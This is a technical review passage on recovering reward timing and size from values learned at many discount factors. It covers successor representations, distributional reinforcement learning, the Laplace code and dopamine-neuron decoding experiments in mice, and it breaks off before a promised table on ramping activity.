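One discount factor may not be enough to tell which state an agent will reach first. Suppose an agent is certain to pass through state X after 10 steps, has a 30% chance of passing through state Y after 2 steps, and never returns to either. At γ = 0.9, the entry for X is 0.35 and the entry for Y is 0.24, so the state reached later has the larger entry. At γ = 0.99, the entries are 0.90 and 0.29. The two-value formula for a single reward, applied to each state's two entries, gives the correct delays of 10 and 2 steps,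 and its "size" is the probability of the visit. If every visit were certain and never repeated, the entry for a state reached after t steps would be γ^t, and one discount factor would be enough.

Momennejad and Howard show that the successor representations across discounts are the Laplace transform of the future states. They approximate its inverse with Post's formula, in the form that Shankar and Howard developed for their model of memory, which takes a fixed weighted sum of entries at neighbouring discounts. Each unit that computes such a sum responds most strongly when s′ is a particular number of steps away. Together, the units form a rough timeline for s′, and comparing the timelines of different states gives their order.

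As an animal approaches a goal, M(s, s′) for the goal rises steadily at every discount, but neurons that invert it should become active one after another, each at its own distance from the goal. Momennejad and Howard point to recordings from animals and people in which some cells fire at specific distances from a goal. These recordings match the prediction only qualitatively, so they don't show how precisely the method would work on learned, noisy representations. Post's formula needs very accurate values, even when applied to successor representations.

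"Distance" here means the number of steps the agent will take under its policy, which may be much larger than the number of steps in the shortest route. An agent that starts at the closed end of a corridor and wanders at random needs 100 steps on average to reach a point 10 steps away.

Momennejad and Howard also suggest that an agent could store different policies at different scales and switch between them when its horizon changes. This may help it make decisions, but it would undermine the inversion for the same reason that Q-learning heads with different preferred actions do.

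### Being in a state and first reaching it

In the cycle, inverting M(A, C) perfectly gives a probability of 1 at steps 2, 5, 8 and so on. An observer who wants to know when the agent will reach C needs only the first of these steps. It is easy to pick out in a deterministic cycle, but harder when transitions are random. Suppose the agent goes from A to B half the time and straight from A to C the other half.

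| Steps from A | Probability of being in C | Probability of reaching C for the first time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.375 | 0 |

The middle column alone doesn't show that the agent always reaches C within two steps. A different agent could have the same probability of being in C at each step but sometimes arrive there for the first time at step 4.

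A simple division separates first arrivals from later visits. Let N be the step at which the agent is first in s′. Steps before N add nothing to M(s, s′). At step N the agent is in s′, so the visits from then on, discounted from that moment, add up to M(s′, s′) on average, however the agent got there. Discounting them from the present instead multiplies them by a further γ^N. Hence

M(s, s′) = E[γ^N] × M(s′, s′),

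and dividing by M(s′, s′) gives

M(s, s′)/M(s′, s′) = E[γ^N] = Σ γ^t P(N = t).

The right-hand side is another power series in γ, and its coefficients are the probabilities of first reaching s′ at each step. An observer can therefore recover these probabilities by applying the same inversion to the ratio. In the original cycle, M(C, C) is 1/(1 − γ³), so the ratio is γ² and inversion gives a single arrival at step 2. With the shortcut, the ratio is 0.5γ + 0.5γ², which matches the last column of the table.

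Forgetting the division can cause large errors. At discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99, M(A, C) is 2.99 and 33.00. If an observer puts these values straight into the two-value formula, the result is a single visit after 25 steps. Using the ratios, 0.81 and 0.98, gives the correct answer of 2 steps.

The derivation assumes that the state contains everything relevant about the past and that the policy stays fixed. It allows for runs that never reach s′, which count as γ^N = 0, so the arrival probabilities may add up to less than 1. One discount is therefore still not enough. A ratio of 0.81 at γ = 0.9 could mean that the agent is certain to arrive after 2 steps, or that it has a 90% chance of arriving after 1 step and otherwise never arrives. At γ = 0.99, the ratio would be 0.98 in the first case and 0.89 in the second.

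The ratio is also sensitive to errors at high discount factors, where its numerator and denominator are large and nearly equal. In the cycle at γ = 0.99, they are 33.00 and 33.67. An observer who knows that the agent will certainly reach C can calculate the arrival time from one discount factor, but at γ = 0.99, a 1% error in either number changes the result by about one step. At γ = 0.9, the same percentage error changes it by about a tenth of a step.

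An agent can also learn E[γ^N] directly by ending the count at the first visit. The TD target for s′ is 1, and the target for any other state is γ times the estimate for the next state. E[γ^N] is the more useful quantity when a reward disappears once the agent has collected it. In the cycle at γ = 0.9, food in C that the agent can eat only once has a value of 0.81 from A, whereas food that reappears before every visit has a value of 2.99.

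### From future states to future rewards

An agent that has M needs only the average reward R(s′) in each state to calculate its values:

V(s, γ) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′),

where the sum runs over all states s′. Tano and colleagues use this to obtain their reward code, which also has a separate value for each of many reward thresholds. The probability that the reward at step t exceeds a threshold is a sum over states. Each term is the probability of being in that state at step t, multiplied by the probability that the reward there exceeds the threshold. The second factor is the same whenever the agent visits, so it can move outside the discounted sum over steps. For each threshold, one fixed list of weights therefore turns the successor representation into the correct value at every discount.

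Truncated SVD and Tikhonov regularisation are also weighted sums, so an observer can use them before or after this step and get the same reward timeline. Going through the states first helps when rewards move. If the reward in the cycle moves from C to B, the agent changes its weights and immediately expects reward at steps 1, 4 and 7 starting from A, instead of 2, 5 and 8. If it had learned a bank of ordinary values instead, it would have to relearn them.

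Successor representations can't in general be recovered from values, because two states with the same reward contribute to the values in the same way. Successor representations also take more memory. With 100 states and ten discount factors, a bank of them contains 100,000 numbers, compared with 1,000 for a bank of values.

Tano and colleagues suggest applying their method to variables other than reward. If the learning units responded to the animal's location, inverting their predictions would give a map of where the animal expects to be at each future time.

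### Horizons in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex

Such predictions might exist in the hippocampus, a brain structure involved in memory and navigation. Momennejad reviews experiments in which people learned a short sequence of states and then had to adapt to a change. They were slower and less accurate when the routes between states had changed than when the rewards had changed. Stored multi-step predictions would explain this, since new rewards change only the weights R(s′), while a new route makes M out of date. In a brain-scanning version of the experiment, people made more mistakes if activity at the starting state still resembled activity for a state that no longer followed it.

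These experiments tested for multi-step predictions, but not for several discounts. Momennejad also describes a study with Brunec that looked for a range of horizons in existing fMRI scans, which measure brain activity indirectly, through changes in blood flow. The scans came from people navigating a virtual version of Toronto. In one condition, they found their way to a known goal from memory, and in the other, they followed an arrow through an unfamiliar part of the city without knowing the goal.

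For each point on a participant's path, Brunec and Momennejad averaged the activity patterns at later points, using discount weights. They measured how similar this average was to the pattern at the current point, and repeated the comparison for different discount factors and brain regions.

| Brain region | Predictive horizon |
|---|---|
| Posterior hippocampus (towards the back) | About 25 m |
| Anterior hippocampus and orbitofrontal cortex | About 100 to 300 m |
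| Anterior prefrontal cortex (at the front of the brain) | Up to about 1 km |

The longest horizons in the prefrontal cortex appeared only when participants were heading for a known goal. With the arrow, the horizons extended no further than what participants could have seen on the screen.

The results fit a gradient of discounts, but activity that merely changes slowly would also look similar over long stretches of a path, whether or not it predicts anything. The difference between the two conditions is evidence against slowness alone being the explanation, though the participants' familiarity with the area also differed. The researchers chose the discount weights and tested how well they fit. They did not combine several horizons to work out when a participant would reach a place.

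*Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping* (Bennett, de Cothi and colleagues, 2026) compares two neighbouring brain regions in rodents. CA1 is part of the hippocampus and has many place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular location. The subiculum receives input from CA1 and is the hippocampus's main output. The paper's model starts with 400 artificial place cells and learns successor representations over them from the paths of real rodents. Rodents tend to run along walls and pause in corners, so cells with a long horizon should respond along whole walls or in several corners.

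Bennett and colleagues varied the model's discount factor to find the best match for each recorded cell. The best-matching discount factors peaked at about 0.995 in the subiculum and 0.9 in CA1. Since the model takes 10 to 12 steps per second, these correspond to horizons of roughly 20 seconds and 1 second.

The evidence is stronger for the subiculum than for CA1. The researchers measured how similar activity was between different parts of the enclosure, in each model and in recordings from 14 rodents, and correlated the two. The correlation was 0.89 for the predictive model, 0.79 for the artificial place cells alone and 0.85 for a predictive model that had learned from random paths. In CA1, with recordings from eight rats, the corresponding correlations were 0.85, 0.81 and 0.87, with no significant differences. A best-fitting horizon of 1 second in CA1 may therefore mean only that its cells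 respond to small areas, as ordinary place cells do.

A two-stage version of the model, with a discount factor of 0.9 in the first stage and 0.995 in the second, produced many more cells that respond to walls and corners. If the brain works this way, the second stage weights a state t steps ahead in proportion to 0.995^(t+1) − 0.9^(t+1), rather than exponentially. This weight is greatest after about 29 steps, or roughly 3 seconds. An inversion that assumed exponential discounting in the subiculum would then give the wrong times.

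### Models that sample a future state

A table of M is impossible when states are camera images or the exact positions of a robot's joints, because an agent may never be in precisely the same state twice. Janner (2021), in *The successor representation, gamma-models, and infinite-horizon prediction*, describes a method for such continuous states. A γ-model is a network that takes the current state and generates an example of a future one, at a random number of steps ahead. The probability of t steps is

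(1 − γ) γ^(t−1), for t = 1, 2, 3 and so on,

so the average is the effective horizon. The share of samples that fall in a region estimates the discounted probability of being there. In the cycle, a perfect γ-model with γ = 0.9 would return B in 37% of samples from A, C in 33% and A itself in 30%.

Later papers call these networks geometric horizon models. An agent can train one with a form of TD learning. With probability 1 − γ, the target is the state that came next. Otherwise, the target is a sample that the network generates from that next state. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) notes that this training was difficult with earlier kinds of generative network, especially at high discount factors. Recent versions use flow matching, which turns random noise into a sample through a series of small changes.

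The ratio formula needs a correction here, because a γ-model starts counting at the next step and scales its probabilities to add up to 1. If m(s, s′) is the share of samples from s that are in a different state s′, the discounted first arrival is

E[γ^N] = γ m(s, s′) / (1 − γ + γ m(s′, s′)).

In the cycle at γ = 0.9, this gives the correct value of 0.81 for reaching C from A. Dividing m(A, C) by m(C, C) instead gives 1.11, which is impossible because an average of γ^N cannot exceed 1.

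Continuous states cause a further problem, since the observer has to ask about a region instead of a single state. How long the agent stays in the region, and how soon it returns, may depend on where it enters. If it does, the denominator varies with the entry point and the ratio is no longer exact. One solution is to train the model as if the agent stayed in the region forever once it entered. The probability of being there at step t is then the probability of having arrived by step t, so the increase from step t − 1 to step t is the probability of first arriving at step t. Chung and colleagues treat the end states of their tasks this way, though they do so to make learning stable.

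Researchers have combined γ-models at several discounts, but apparently not to recover timing. Farebrother and colleagues, whose network takes γ as an input, combine them to evaluate plans made up of several policies. For example, a robot might first follow a policy for reaching a door, then switch to one for reaching a table with a probability of 10% at each step. If the overall discount is 0.99, the discount for the first policy is 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891. The planner samples a state from the first policy at this discount, then starts from that state and samples another from the second policy at 0.99. It averages the rewards in the two states with weights of 0.09 and 0.91, and divides by 1 − 0.99 to estimate the plan's value.

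On long tasks, planning with these models improved performance by 200% relative to planning single actions with a one-step model. The samples still don't show how long the robot will take to reach the door.

In principle, an observer could take samples at several discounts, calculate the ratio for each and invert the results. Sampling error alone would limit the precision. With 10,000 samples, an estimated probability of 0.3 has a typical error of about 0.005. Given the resolution limits for inversion, an observer with errors of that size could at best distinguish arrival times that differ by a factor of about 3.5. Making the error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many samples, and more samples would not remove the network's own errors.

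Chung and colleagues point out that one can't tell how many steps ahead a state sampled from a geometric horizon model lies. They therefore give their network the number of steps as an input. For one step, the training target is the state that came next. For n + 1 steps, it is a state that the network samples n steps ahead of that next state. The network thus learns the distribution over states at each step directly, so there is no need to recover it by inversion.

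Their agent learned from fixed datasets of robot and puzzle tasks. It succeeded more often than an otherwise identical agent with a geometric horizon model on 50 standard tasks (55% to 48%) and 25 long ones (22% to 16%). On 25 tasks with poor-quality data, the two were nearly equal (39% and 38%). These success rates don't measure how accurately the network predicts when a state will be reached. The network's predictions for distant steps build on its predictions for nearer ones, so errors can accumulate. Chung and colleagues increase the horizon gradually during training because long-range predictions are inaccurate at first.

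If the observer only wants to predict the policy that collected the data, an even simpler option is to train a network to estimate the delay directly, without any inversion. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* describes training a geometric horizon model on recorded runs, with the state k steps later as the target. The recording contains k, but the finished model returns only a state. The network could be trained to predict k as well. The runs would have to be long enough, because at γ = 0.99, 13% of the weight falls on states more than 200 steps ahead, which a 200-step run can't contain.

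## What would even a perfect set of values leave out?

A value is an average over many possible futures. So even exact values at every discount factor determine only the average reward at each step, and very different sets of possible futures can have the same averages.

Suppose the inversion gives an expected reward of 1 after five steps. The agent may be certain it will receive 1, or it may see an even chance of receiving 2 or nothing. Both have the value γ⁵ at every discount factor γ. If no reward arrives, the agent was wrong in the first case, but in the second it had given this outcome a 50% chance. Gains and losses can also cancel. An even chance of gaining or losing 10 looks the same as no reward, so an observer would miss a serious risk.

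Small rewards and unlikely rewards also look the same. *ChronoSRL* (2026), a paper on reaching goals, compares two actions that both take exactly 200 steps when they succeed, but one succeeds 90% of the time and the other 10%. If the goal is worth 1, the two-value formula gives a delay of 200 steps for both and sizes of 0.9 and 0.1. An observer who doesn't know what the goal is worth can't tell whether 0.1 is a small reward or a larger one that is unlikely.

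With more than one step, the averages also leave out how rewards depend on each other. All the futures below have the value 0.5γ³ + 0.5γ⁷.

| Future | Rewards | Total reward | Return at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two halves | 0.5 at step 3 and 0.5 at step 7 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Either step | 1 at step 3 or 1 at step 7, equally likely | 1 | 0.73 or 0.48 |
| Both or neither | 1 at both steps or nothing, equally likely | 2 or 0 | 1.21 or 0 |

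Inversion gives 0.5 at steps 3 and 7 in all three cases. Suppose the observer sees no reward at step 3. If the agent expected a reward of 0.5 at each step, it was wrong. If it expected a reward of 1 at only one of the steps, that reward should arrive at step 7. If it expected a reward at both steps or neither, nothing more will come.

### Learning a distribution of returns

Distributional reinforcement learning replaces the average return with the probabilities of all possible returns. DeepMind (2020) illustrates the idea with a computer-controlled figure that jumps across a gap and either lands or falls. The average of the two returns may never occur.

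The learning rule resembles ordinary TD learning. If Z(s) is the uncertain return from state s, it has the same distribution as r_0 + γ Z(s′). An agent can't store an arbitrary distribution, so it needs a simplified form. *φTD* (Mousseau, Kastner and colleagues, 2026) describes the two usual choices. Categorical methods fix a grid of possible returns and learn the probability of each, while quantile methods fix equal probabilities and learn the corresponding returns. Multiplying by γ and adding a reward generally gives a distribution that no longer has the chosen form, so the agent has to approximate it after every update. φTD avoids computing this approximation explicitly by comparing the distributions' Fourier transforms, which lets it learn the returns and their probabilities together.

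The distribution of returns distinguishes the three futures in the table, but at a single discount factor it mixes the size of a reward with its delay, as a single value does. Tano and colleagues therefore argue for learning the distribution of the reward at each future step instead.

### The Laplace code

Their method, the Laplace code, is the one with many reward thresholds mentioned earlier. In its basic form, it consists of many units, each with a discount factor γ and a threshold θ. Each unit applies the ordinary TD update to a signal f(r), which is 1 if the reward exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise, so its error is

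δ = f(r_0) + γ V(s′, θ, γ) − V(s, θ, γ).

The average of a signal that is always 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1. The unit's estimate thus converges to

V(s, θ, γ) = Σ γ^t P(r_t > θ).

Inverting the estimates of all units that share a threshold therefore gives, for each step, the probability that the reward exceeds that threshold. Subtracting this probability from the one for the next lower threshold gives the probability that the reward lies between the two thresholds.

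The table shows how this separates the certain reward from the gamble, using γ = 0.9 and a delay of five steps.

| Quantity learned | Certain reward of 1 | Even chance of 2 or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary value | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Estimate for threshold 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Estimate for threshold 1.5 | 0 | 0.30 |

With enough discount factors, inverting the estimates gives probabilities at step 5 of 1 and 0 for the certain reward, and 0.5 and 0.5 for the gamble. In practice, Tano and colleagues use smooth S-shaped signals instead of sharp thresholds, which slightly blurs the recovered sizes. In one of their tests, the agent receives 2 or −2 at each of the first two steps and 1 or −1 at each of the next two. When gains and losses are equally likely, every ordinary value is zero, but the Laplace code recovers all four distributions.

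The agent loses nothing by learning thresholds instead of ordinary values. If the thresholds are closely spaced, the ordinary value at a given discount factor is the sum of the differences between neighbouring estimates at that discount factor, each multiplied by the reward size it stands for.

### Why each unit can learn alone

Each unit in the Laplace code needs only the reward and its own estimate for the next state. This was its main attraction for Tano and colleagues, who wanted a rule that brain cells could follow. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) had proposed that dopamine neurons learn a distribution of returns, with some units more optimistic than others. In that scheme, a unit's error depends on a random sample from the whole distribution at the next state. To draw that sample, the brain would first have to find a distribution that fits all the units' estimates.

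A small example in Tano and colleagues' supplement shows that optimistic and pessimistic units give wrong answers if each uses only its own estimate. From the starting state, the agent goes to A or B with equal probability. A leads to a reward of 1, and B leads to 1 or 2 with equal probability. The reward is therefore 1 in 75% of runs and 2 in 25%.

A unit can average probabilities over the next states, but not quantiles. A unit meant to learn the 60% quantile (the smallest return that at least 60% of runs don't exceed) correctly learns 1 at A and 2 at B. At the starting state, it receives those two numbers equally often and learns 2, though the correct answer is 1. A Laplace unit with a threshold of 1.5 learns probabilities of 0 at A and 0.5 at B. Their average, 0.25, is the correct probability at the starting state.

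### When rewards depend on each other

For both the either-step and both-or-neither futures, the basic Laplace code gives a 50% chance of a reward of 1 at step 3 and a 50% chance of a reward of 1 at step 7. It contains the distribution of the reward at each step but not how the rewards at different steps are related, so in general an observer can't work out the distribution of the total return from it.

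An exception is a task in which every run ends with its only non-zero reward. The probability of a return G is then

P(return = G) = Σ P(r_t = G/γ^t),

because different delays are alternatives that can't happen together. Chess and Go are examples. For the either-step future at γ = 0.9, the formula correctly gives returns of 0.73 and 0.48 with equal probability. For the both-or-neither future it gives the same answer, although the true returns are 1.21 and 0.

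Tano and colleagues' full code adds a third property, a memory length n. A unit with memory n waits n steps before updating its estimate for a state. It then applies its threshold to a sum of consecutive rewards:

r_t + g r_(t+1) + … + g^n r_(t+n),

where g is one discount factor chosen for the task. Inverting over the units' own discount factors gives the distribution of this sum for each starting step t. With n = 4 and g = 1, the sum starting at step 3 includes step 7. It is always 1 in the either-step future and is 0 or 2 in the both-or-neither future, so the code can now tell them apart. With any shorter memory, no sum contains both rewards.

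If the memory covers the whole run, the code can recover the distribution of the total return in any task. But the agent must then wait until the end of the run to learn, which TD learning was meant to avoid. The result also applies only to the discount factor g. The supplement outlines a version for any discount factor, but leaves a practical way of computing it to future work.

Even the distributions of all such sums don't always determine which rewards occur together. Suppose one agent expects the rewards at two successive steps to be (0, 1), (1, 2) or (2, 0), and another expects (1, 0), (2, 1) or (0, 2), with each agent's three pairs equally likely. At each step, both agents expect 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and with g = 1 both expect a total of 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. Yet if the reward at the first step is 0, the first agent expects 1 next and the second expects 2.

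### Size, noise and the reviewers' objections

The full code needs a unit for every combination of threshold, discount factor and memory length. With N of each, that makes N³ units, compared with N for the code that Dabney and colleagues proposed. A reviewer of Tano and colleagues' paper for the NeurIPS conference estimated that 300 discount factors, 20 thresholds and 100 memory lengths would take about 600,000 dopamine neurons. The reviewer concluded that a brain using this code could have only a few values of at least one property, which would limit what it could learn. According to the paper's supplement, the code needs N² units without memory, while Dabney and colleagues' code needs fewer units but has to solve an optimisation problem at every step.

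This is less of an obstacle for an artificial agent. Learned values are rarely accurate enough for more than about ten well-spaced discount factors to help, so 20 thresholds would take about 200 outputs without memory. Noise is a bigger problem. Dividing the rewards among 20 ranges leaves an average probability of 5% in each. An error of one percentage point in a recovered probability is a fifth of that average, and inversion can make the errors much larger. An observer who only wants to know whether a large loss is possible could use one or two thresholds instead.

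Inversion across discount factors requires all the neurons to use the same thresholds, and the same reviewer asked how they would come to do so. The published paper suggests that thresholds adapt to the rewards an animal often receives, but it doesn't explain how neurons with different discount factors would stay matched. In an artificial agent, a designer can set the thresholds.

Reviewers also noted that the experiments were small and that the method evaluates a fixed policy rather than learning a better one. The restriction to a fixed policy matters little for reading a trained agent, since inversion requires a single policy anyway. The small experiments matter more, because Tano and colleagues left open how the code would behave in a deep network. Reviewers most often complained that the paper was hard to follow. The NeurIPS meta-review asked for a longer background section, and the published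 version has one.

### Agents that learn size and time together

More recent methods capture different parts of what averages omit. *A Differential Perspective on Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends distributional methods to long-run reward per time step, which gives reward sizes without their timing. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead models when an agent will first reach a goal and stay there for several steps. In *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025) propose a model that learns the joint distribution of reward size and time, and they test the model in mice.

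An agent can also treat time as a second kind of reward. In a grid task in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025), one part of the return falls by 1 at every step, which counts the steps until the run ends, and the other part adds up ordinary rewards. If the only ordinary reward comes at the end, the joint distribution of the two parts shows how large that reward is and when it arrives. The agent often chose poor routes in this task, and the paper suggests that the cause was inaccurate estimates of the return distribution.

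Another approach, used by the agent in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, is to learn a distribution of returns at each of many discount factors. The agent combines these distributions by matching returns by rank, worst with worst and best with best. If runs rank differently at different discount factors, this can combine returns from different runs. Suppose a run brings a reward of either 1 after one step or 3 after 20 steps. The early reward gives the higher return at γ = 0.9 (0.90 against 0.36), but the late one does at γ = 0.99 (2.45 against 0.99). Averaging each run's own two returns gives 0.95 for the early reward and 1.41 for the late one. Matching by rank gives 0.68 and 1.68, a wider spread that makes the future look riskier than it is.

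Separate distributions can't fix this, even if they are exact and cover every discount factor. Suppose the rewards at steps 0, 1 and 2 are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The return is then normal with variance 1 + γ² + γ⁴. If we remove the reward at step 1 and give the other two a correlation of 0.5, the return has the same distribution at every discount factor. An observer therefore couldn't tell whether step 1 brings a reward.

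Even a perfect set of values would leave out which returns at different discount factors belong to the same run. *Decoupling Time and Risk* leaves learning the joint distribution of these returns to future work. In *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences*, Debes and Tuytelaars (2026) develop a method for returns with several parts, and name returns at several discount factors as a special case. Their agent represents the distribution by a set of examples. For a bank, each example would contain the returns of one possible run at all the discount factors.

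An observer could then invert each example separately. If every run lasts at most n steps, exact returns at n discount factors determine its rewards, and the full set of examples shows which rewards occur together. When each run has only one reward, two discount factors are enough. In the earlier case of a reward of 2 after either 2 or 20 steps, the average values gave an estimated delay of 6.9 steps. A run with the 2-step delay has returns of 1.62 and 1.96, and a run with the 20-step delay has returns of 0.24 and 1.64. The two-value formula recovers the correct delay from each pair. Errors in the examples would still grow during inversion, as errors in ordinary values do.

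Learning such a joint distribution reliably is difficult. Debes and Tuytelaars compare the predicted and target distributions along many directions, where each direction is a weighted sum of the returns. They prove that repeated exact updates converge with random directions if all the returns share one discount factor. For different discount factors, their proof requires always using the direction in which the two distributions differ most. This choice biases learning when the agent sees only one next state at a time, as it normally does. In their chain task, methods with this bias became much less accurate. Debes and Tuytelaars leave open whether any practical method can avoid this bias and still be guaranteed to converge for different discount factors.

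One of the biased methods still scored very well in six Atari games. Debes and Tuytelaars suggest that choosing good actions may depend mainly on the average return, which biased methods can still learn accurately.

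## How was reward timing decoded from dopamine neurons in mice?

Masset and colleagues, whose simulated decoders could tell a reward's delay from three values, also looked in the brain for values at many discount factors. Using recordings from an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, they estimated a discount factor for each of 50 dopamine neurons in mice. They then inverted the neurons' responses to an odour to decode when the mice expected water.

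### Why a cue response contains discounted reward

In trained animals, dopamine neurons fire strongly after an unexpected reward and weakly after an expected one. They also fire at a cue that predicts reward, and they fall quiet if the reward then fails to come. A TD error changes in the same way. The review *Updating dopamine reward signals* reports that dopamine responses in monkeys on a multi-step task also followed the difference between the sum of future rewards and the animal's prediction of that sum.

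Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, tested the idea by using light to activate neurons in the nucleus accumbens that carry a value-like signal. Dopamine release followed the TD error of whatever pattern they imposed, even in untrained mice. The decoding of reward times assumes that the TD account is right, but that account still has rivals. Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, quotes Vijay Mohan Namboodiri, who proposed a model in which dopamine signals causal links between events, as saying that the new findings do not "totally rule out" his model.

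No reward arrives when the cue appears, so the TD error is γV(s′) − V(s). If the mouse can't tell in advance which cue is coming, V(s) is the same on every trial, and removing it leaves the discounted value of the reward that the cue predicts. A neuron's responses to cues for different delays therefore trace its discount curve, and the responses of many neurons to one cue form a bank of values at different discount factors.

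### Four odours and four delays

Eight mice each stood on a wheel with their heads fixed, facing three screens and a tube that delivered odours. The screens flashed green to start a trial, and 1.25 seconds later the mouse smelled one of four odours. The flash let the mouse predict when the odour would come, so its neurons were less likely to respond merely to surprise. Water came 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds after the odour, depending on which one it was, so each delay was 2.5 times the one before. When an odour signalled a longer delay, the mice began licking later, so they had learned what the odours meant.

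A session had about 80 trials, or 20 per odour. Kim and colleagues had identified dopamine neurons by making them sensitive to light. Of the 78 identified neurons, Masset and colleagues analysed 50. They left out neurons that fired fewer than two spikes per second after the odours, that lay too far to the side of the target area, or whose responses the discounting model could not predict on trials not used to fit it. The results therefore exclude some neurons that did not discount in the expected way.

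For each neuron, they measured the firing rate between 0.1 and 0.4 seconds after the odour and fitted the curve

firing rate = b + α γ^d,

where d is the delay in seconds, b the neuron's baseline and α its gain. The discount factor γ here applies per second, not per step. Its average over the 50 neurons was 0.56, with a standard deviation of 0.21. The table shows how much of a reward's value would remain for an average neuron and for neurons one standard deviation to either side.

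| Discount factor per second | 0.6 s | 1.5 s | 3.75 s | 9.375 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.00005 |
| 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.004 |
| 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.09 |

At the longest delay, only the neurons with the highest discount factors should still respond noticeably. The other neurons help decode the delay only by staying near their baseline.

When Masset and colleagues fitted the curve separately to two random halves of each neuron's trials, the two sets of discount factors had an average correlation of 0.93. The spread in discount factors is therefore not just noise from a small number of trials. Masset told Harvard's department of molecular and cellular biology that researchers had previously taken this variability for noise. The average discount factor also has some independent support. Campbell and colleagues calculated a discount factor of 0.53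 per second from how dopamine neurons responded to artificial stimulation, though they note that Sousa and colleagues found about 0.9.

Exponential curves fitted the responses slightly better than hyperbolic ones did, on average over all 50 neurons. The fit to any single neuron is weak evidence for either shape, because both curves have three adjustable parameters and there were only four delays. Kobayashi and Schultz had reported the opposite result in 2008. Masset and colleagues think this was because the earlier study used unannounced rewards as its zero-delay condition, and such rewards produce large responses partly through surprise. If single neurons discount exponentially, hyperbolic choices could come from combining them, as in the models of many discounters described earlier.

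### From responses to a timeline

For the decoding, Masset and colleagues used Tikhonov regularisation and repeated the following steps 200 times with different random splits of the trials:

1. Fit the discount factors to one half of the trials.
2. Build the matrix L of discount weights, with one row per neuron and one column for every 100 milliseconds up to 12 seconds.
3. From the other half of the trials, take each neuron's average response to one odour, subtract the baseline and scale the responses so that the highest is 1.
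4. Multiply these responses by the regularised inverse of L, with α = 2.
5. Set all negative results to zero and scale the rest to add up to 1.

The α in step 4 is the regularisation setting, not a neuron's gain. They chose it by plotting the singular values of L and finding where they became negligible. The setting is larger than the 0.05 in the earlier example with three values, but L is also much bigger here. If all 50 neurons had the average discount factor, L's largest singular value would be about 20.

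The last step turns the result into a probability for each delay. It assumes that no reward is negative and that all expected reward arrives within 12 seconds, both of which were true in this task. The step also discards the size of the reward, so the experiment tested only half of what inversion can recover in principle.

### How well it worked

On average, the decoded timelines followed the true delays. Masset and colleagues measured the error as the average distance between the decoded probability and the true delay, and compared it with the error of three alternatives.

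The first alternative shuffled the neurons, pairing each response with another neuron's discount factor. The second replaced the exponential curves in L with fitted hyperbolic ones. The third gave every neuron the average discount factor. This made all the rows of L the same, so L could not be inverted. Instead, the researchers calculated a separate delay from each neuron's response and treated the 50 delays as the timeline.

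The table gives the p-values from one-tailed tests of whether the original method had the smaller error.

| Delay | Against shuffled neurons | Against a single discount factor | Against hyperbolic curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 s | 0.00012 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 s | below 10⁻²⁰ | below 10⁻³¹ | below 10⁻³¹ |
| 3.75 s | below 10⁻²⁰ | 0.0135 | below 10⁻³³ |
| 9.375 s | below 10⁻²⁰ | below 10⁻¹⁴ | below 10⁻³ |

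The tiny p-values are weaker evidence than they look, because the tests compared 200 random splits of the same recordings, and more splits would have made the p-values even smaller. With 200 splits, the lowest possible p-value is about 10⁻³⁴, which occurs when every split favours the same method. A p-value near that limit means that the result hardly depended on how the trials were divided, but it does not measure how likely the result is to recur in other mice.

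At a delay of 0.6 seconds, decoding with the range of discount factors was no more accurate than decoding with a single one. The one-tailed p-value of 1 means that the single factor did better. This is largely because using a single discount factor causes little error at short delays, while regularisation blurs the timeline at every delay. If a neuron with a true discount factor of 0.35 or 0.77 is treated as if it had 0.56, a delay of 0.6 seconds is decoded as 1.1 or 0.3 seconds, an error of at most half a second. A delay of 9.375 seconds is decoded as 17 or 4.2 seconds.

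The scaling in step 3 may also contribute. If Masset and colleagues divided each neuron's responses by its highest response, as they did when plotting the population, then every neuron's response to the 0.6-second odour became 1, the same as for a reward with no delay. All four decoded delays would then be 0.6 seconds too short, a small error for the 9.375-second delay but the entire length of the 0.6-second one. The calculation with a single discount factor avoids this problem by dividing by the fitted gain instead.

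Decoding was about as accurate from the real neurons as from simulated neurons with the same discount factors and number of trials. Masset and colleagues conclude that the amount of data was the main limit on precision. The method also worked, with slightly larger errors, in each of the two mice with enough neurons to try it.

### Ramps on a virtual track

The second task gave another way to estimate the discount factors. Thirteen mice, including the eight from the odour task, watched a virtual corridor move past at constant speed and received water 7.35 seconds after it started moving. They could run on the wheel, but running did not affect the scene. Masset and colleagues analysed 90 neurons over roughly the last four seconds before the water.

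Dopamine activity often climbs gradually as an animal approaches a reward, a pattern known as a ramp. The average activity of all 90 neurons climbed, but activity rose significantly in 53 neurons and fell significantly in 32. In some neurons, it fell first and then rose.

A ramp is puzzling if dopamine is a prediction error, because the reward on this track was entirely predictable. In continuous time, the TD error before the reward arrives is

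δ = dV/dt + ln γ × V.

The first term is the rate at which value rises as the reward gets closer. The second is negative and represents discounting. If V rises at exactly the rate set by the neuron's own discount factor, the two terms cancel and the error stays at zero until the reward. A neuron that has fully learned its own exponential value should therefore show no ramp.

If all neurons instead share one value function, the two terms cancel only for neurons whose discount factor matches it. The table shows the TD error for a reward of 1 and a shared value that rises exponentially at a discount factor of 0.56 per second. In the last row, the shared value is instead 1/(1 + T), where T is the number of seconds left until the reward.

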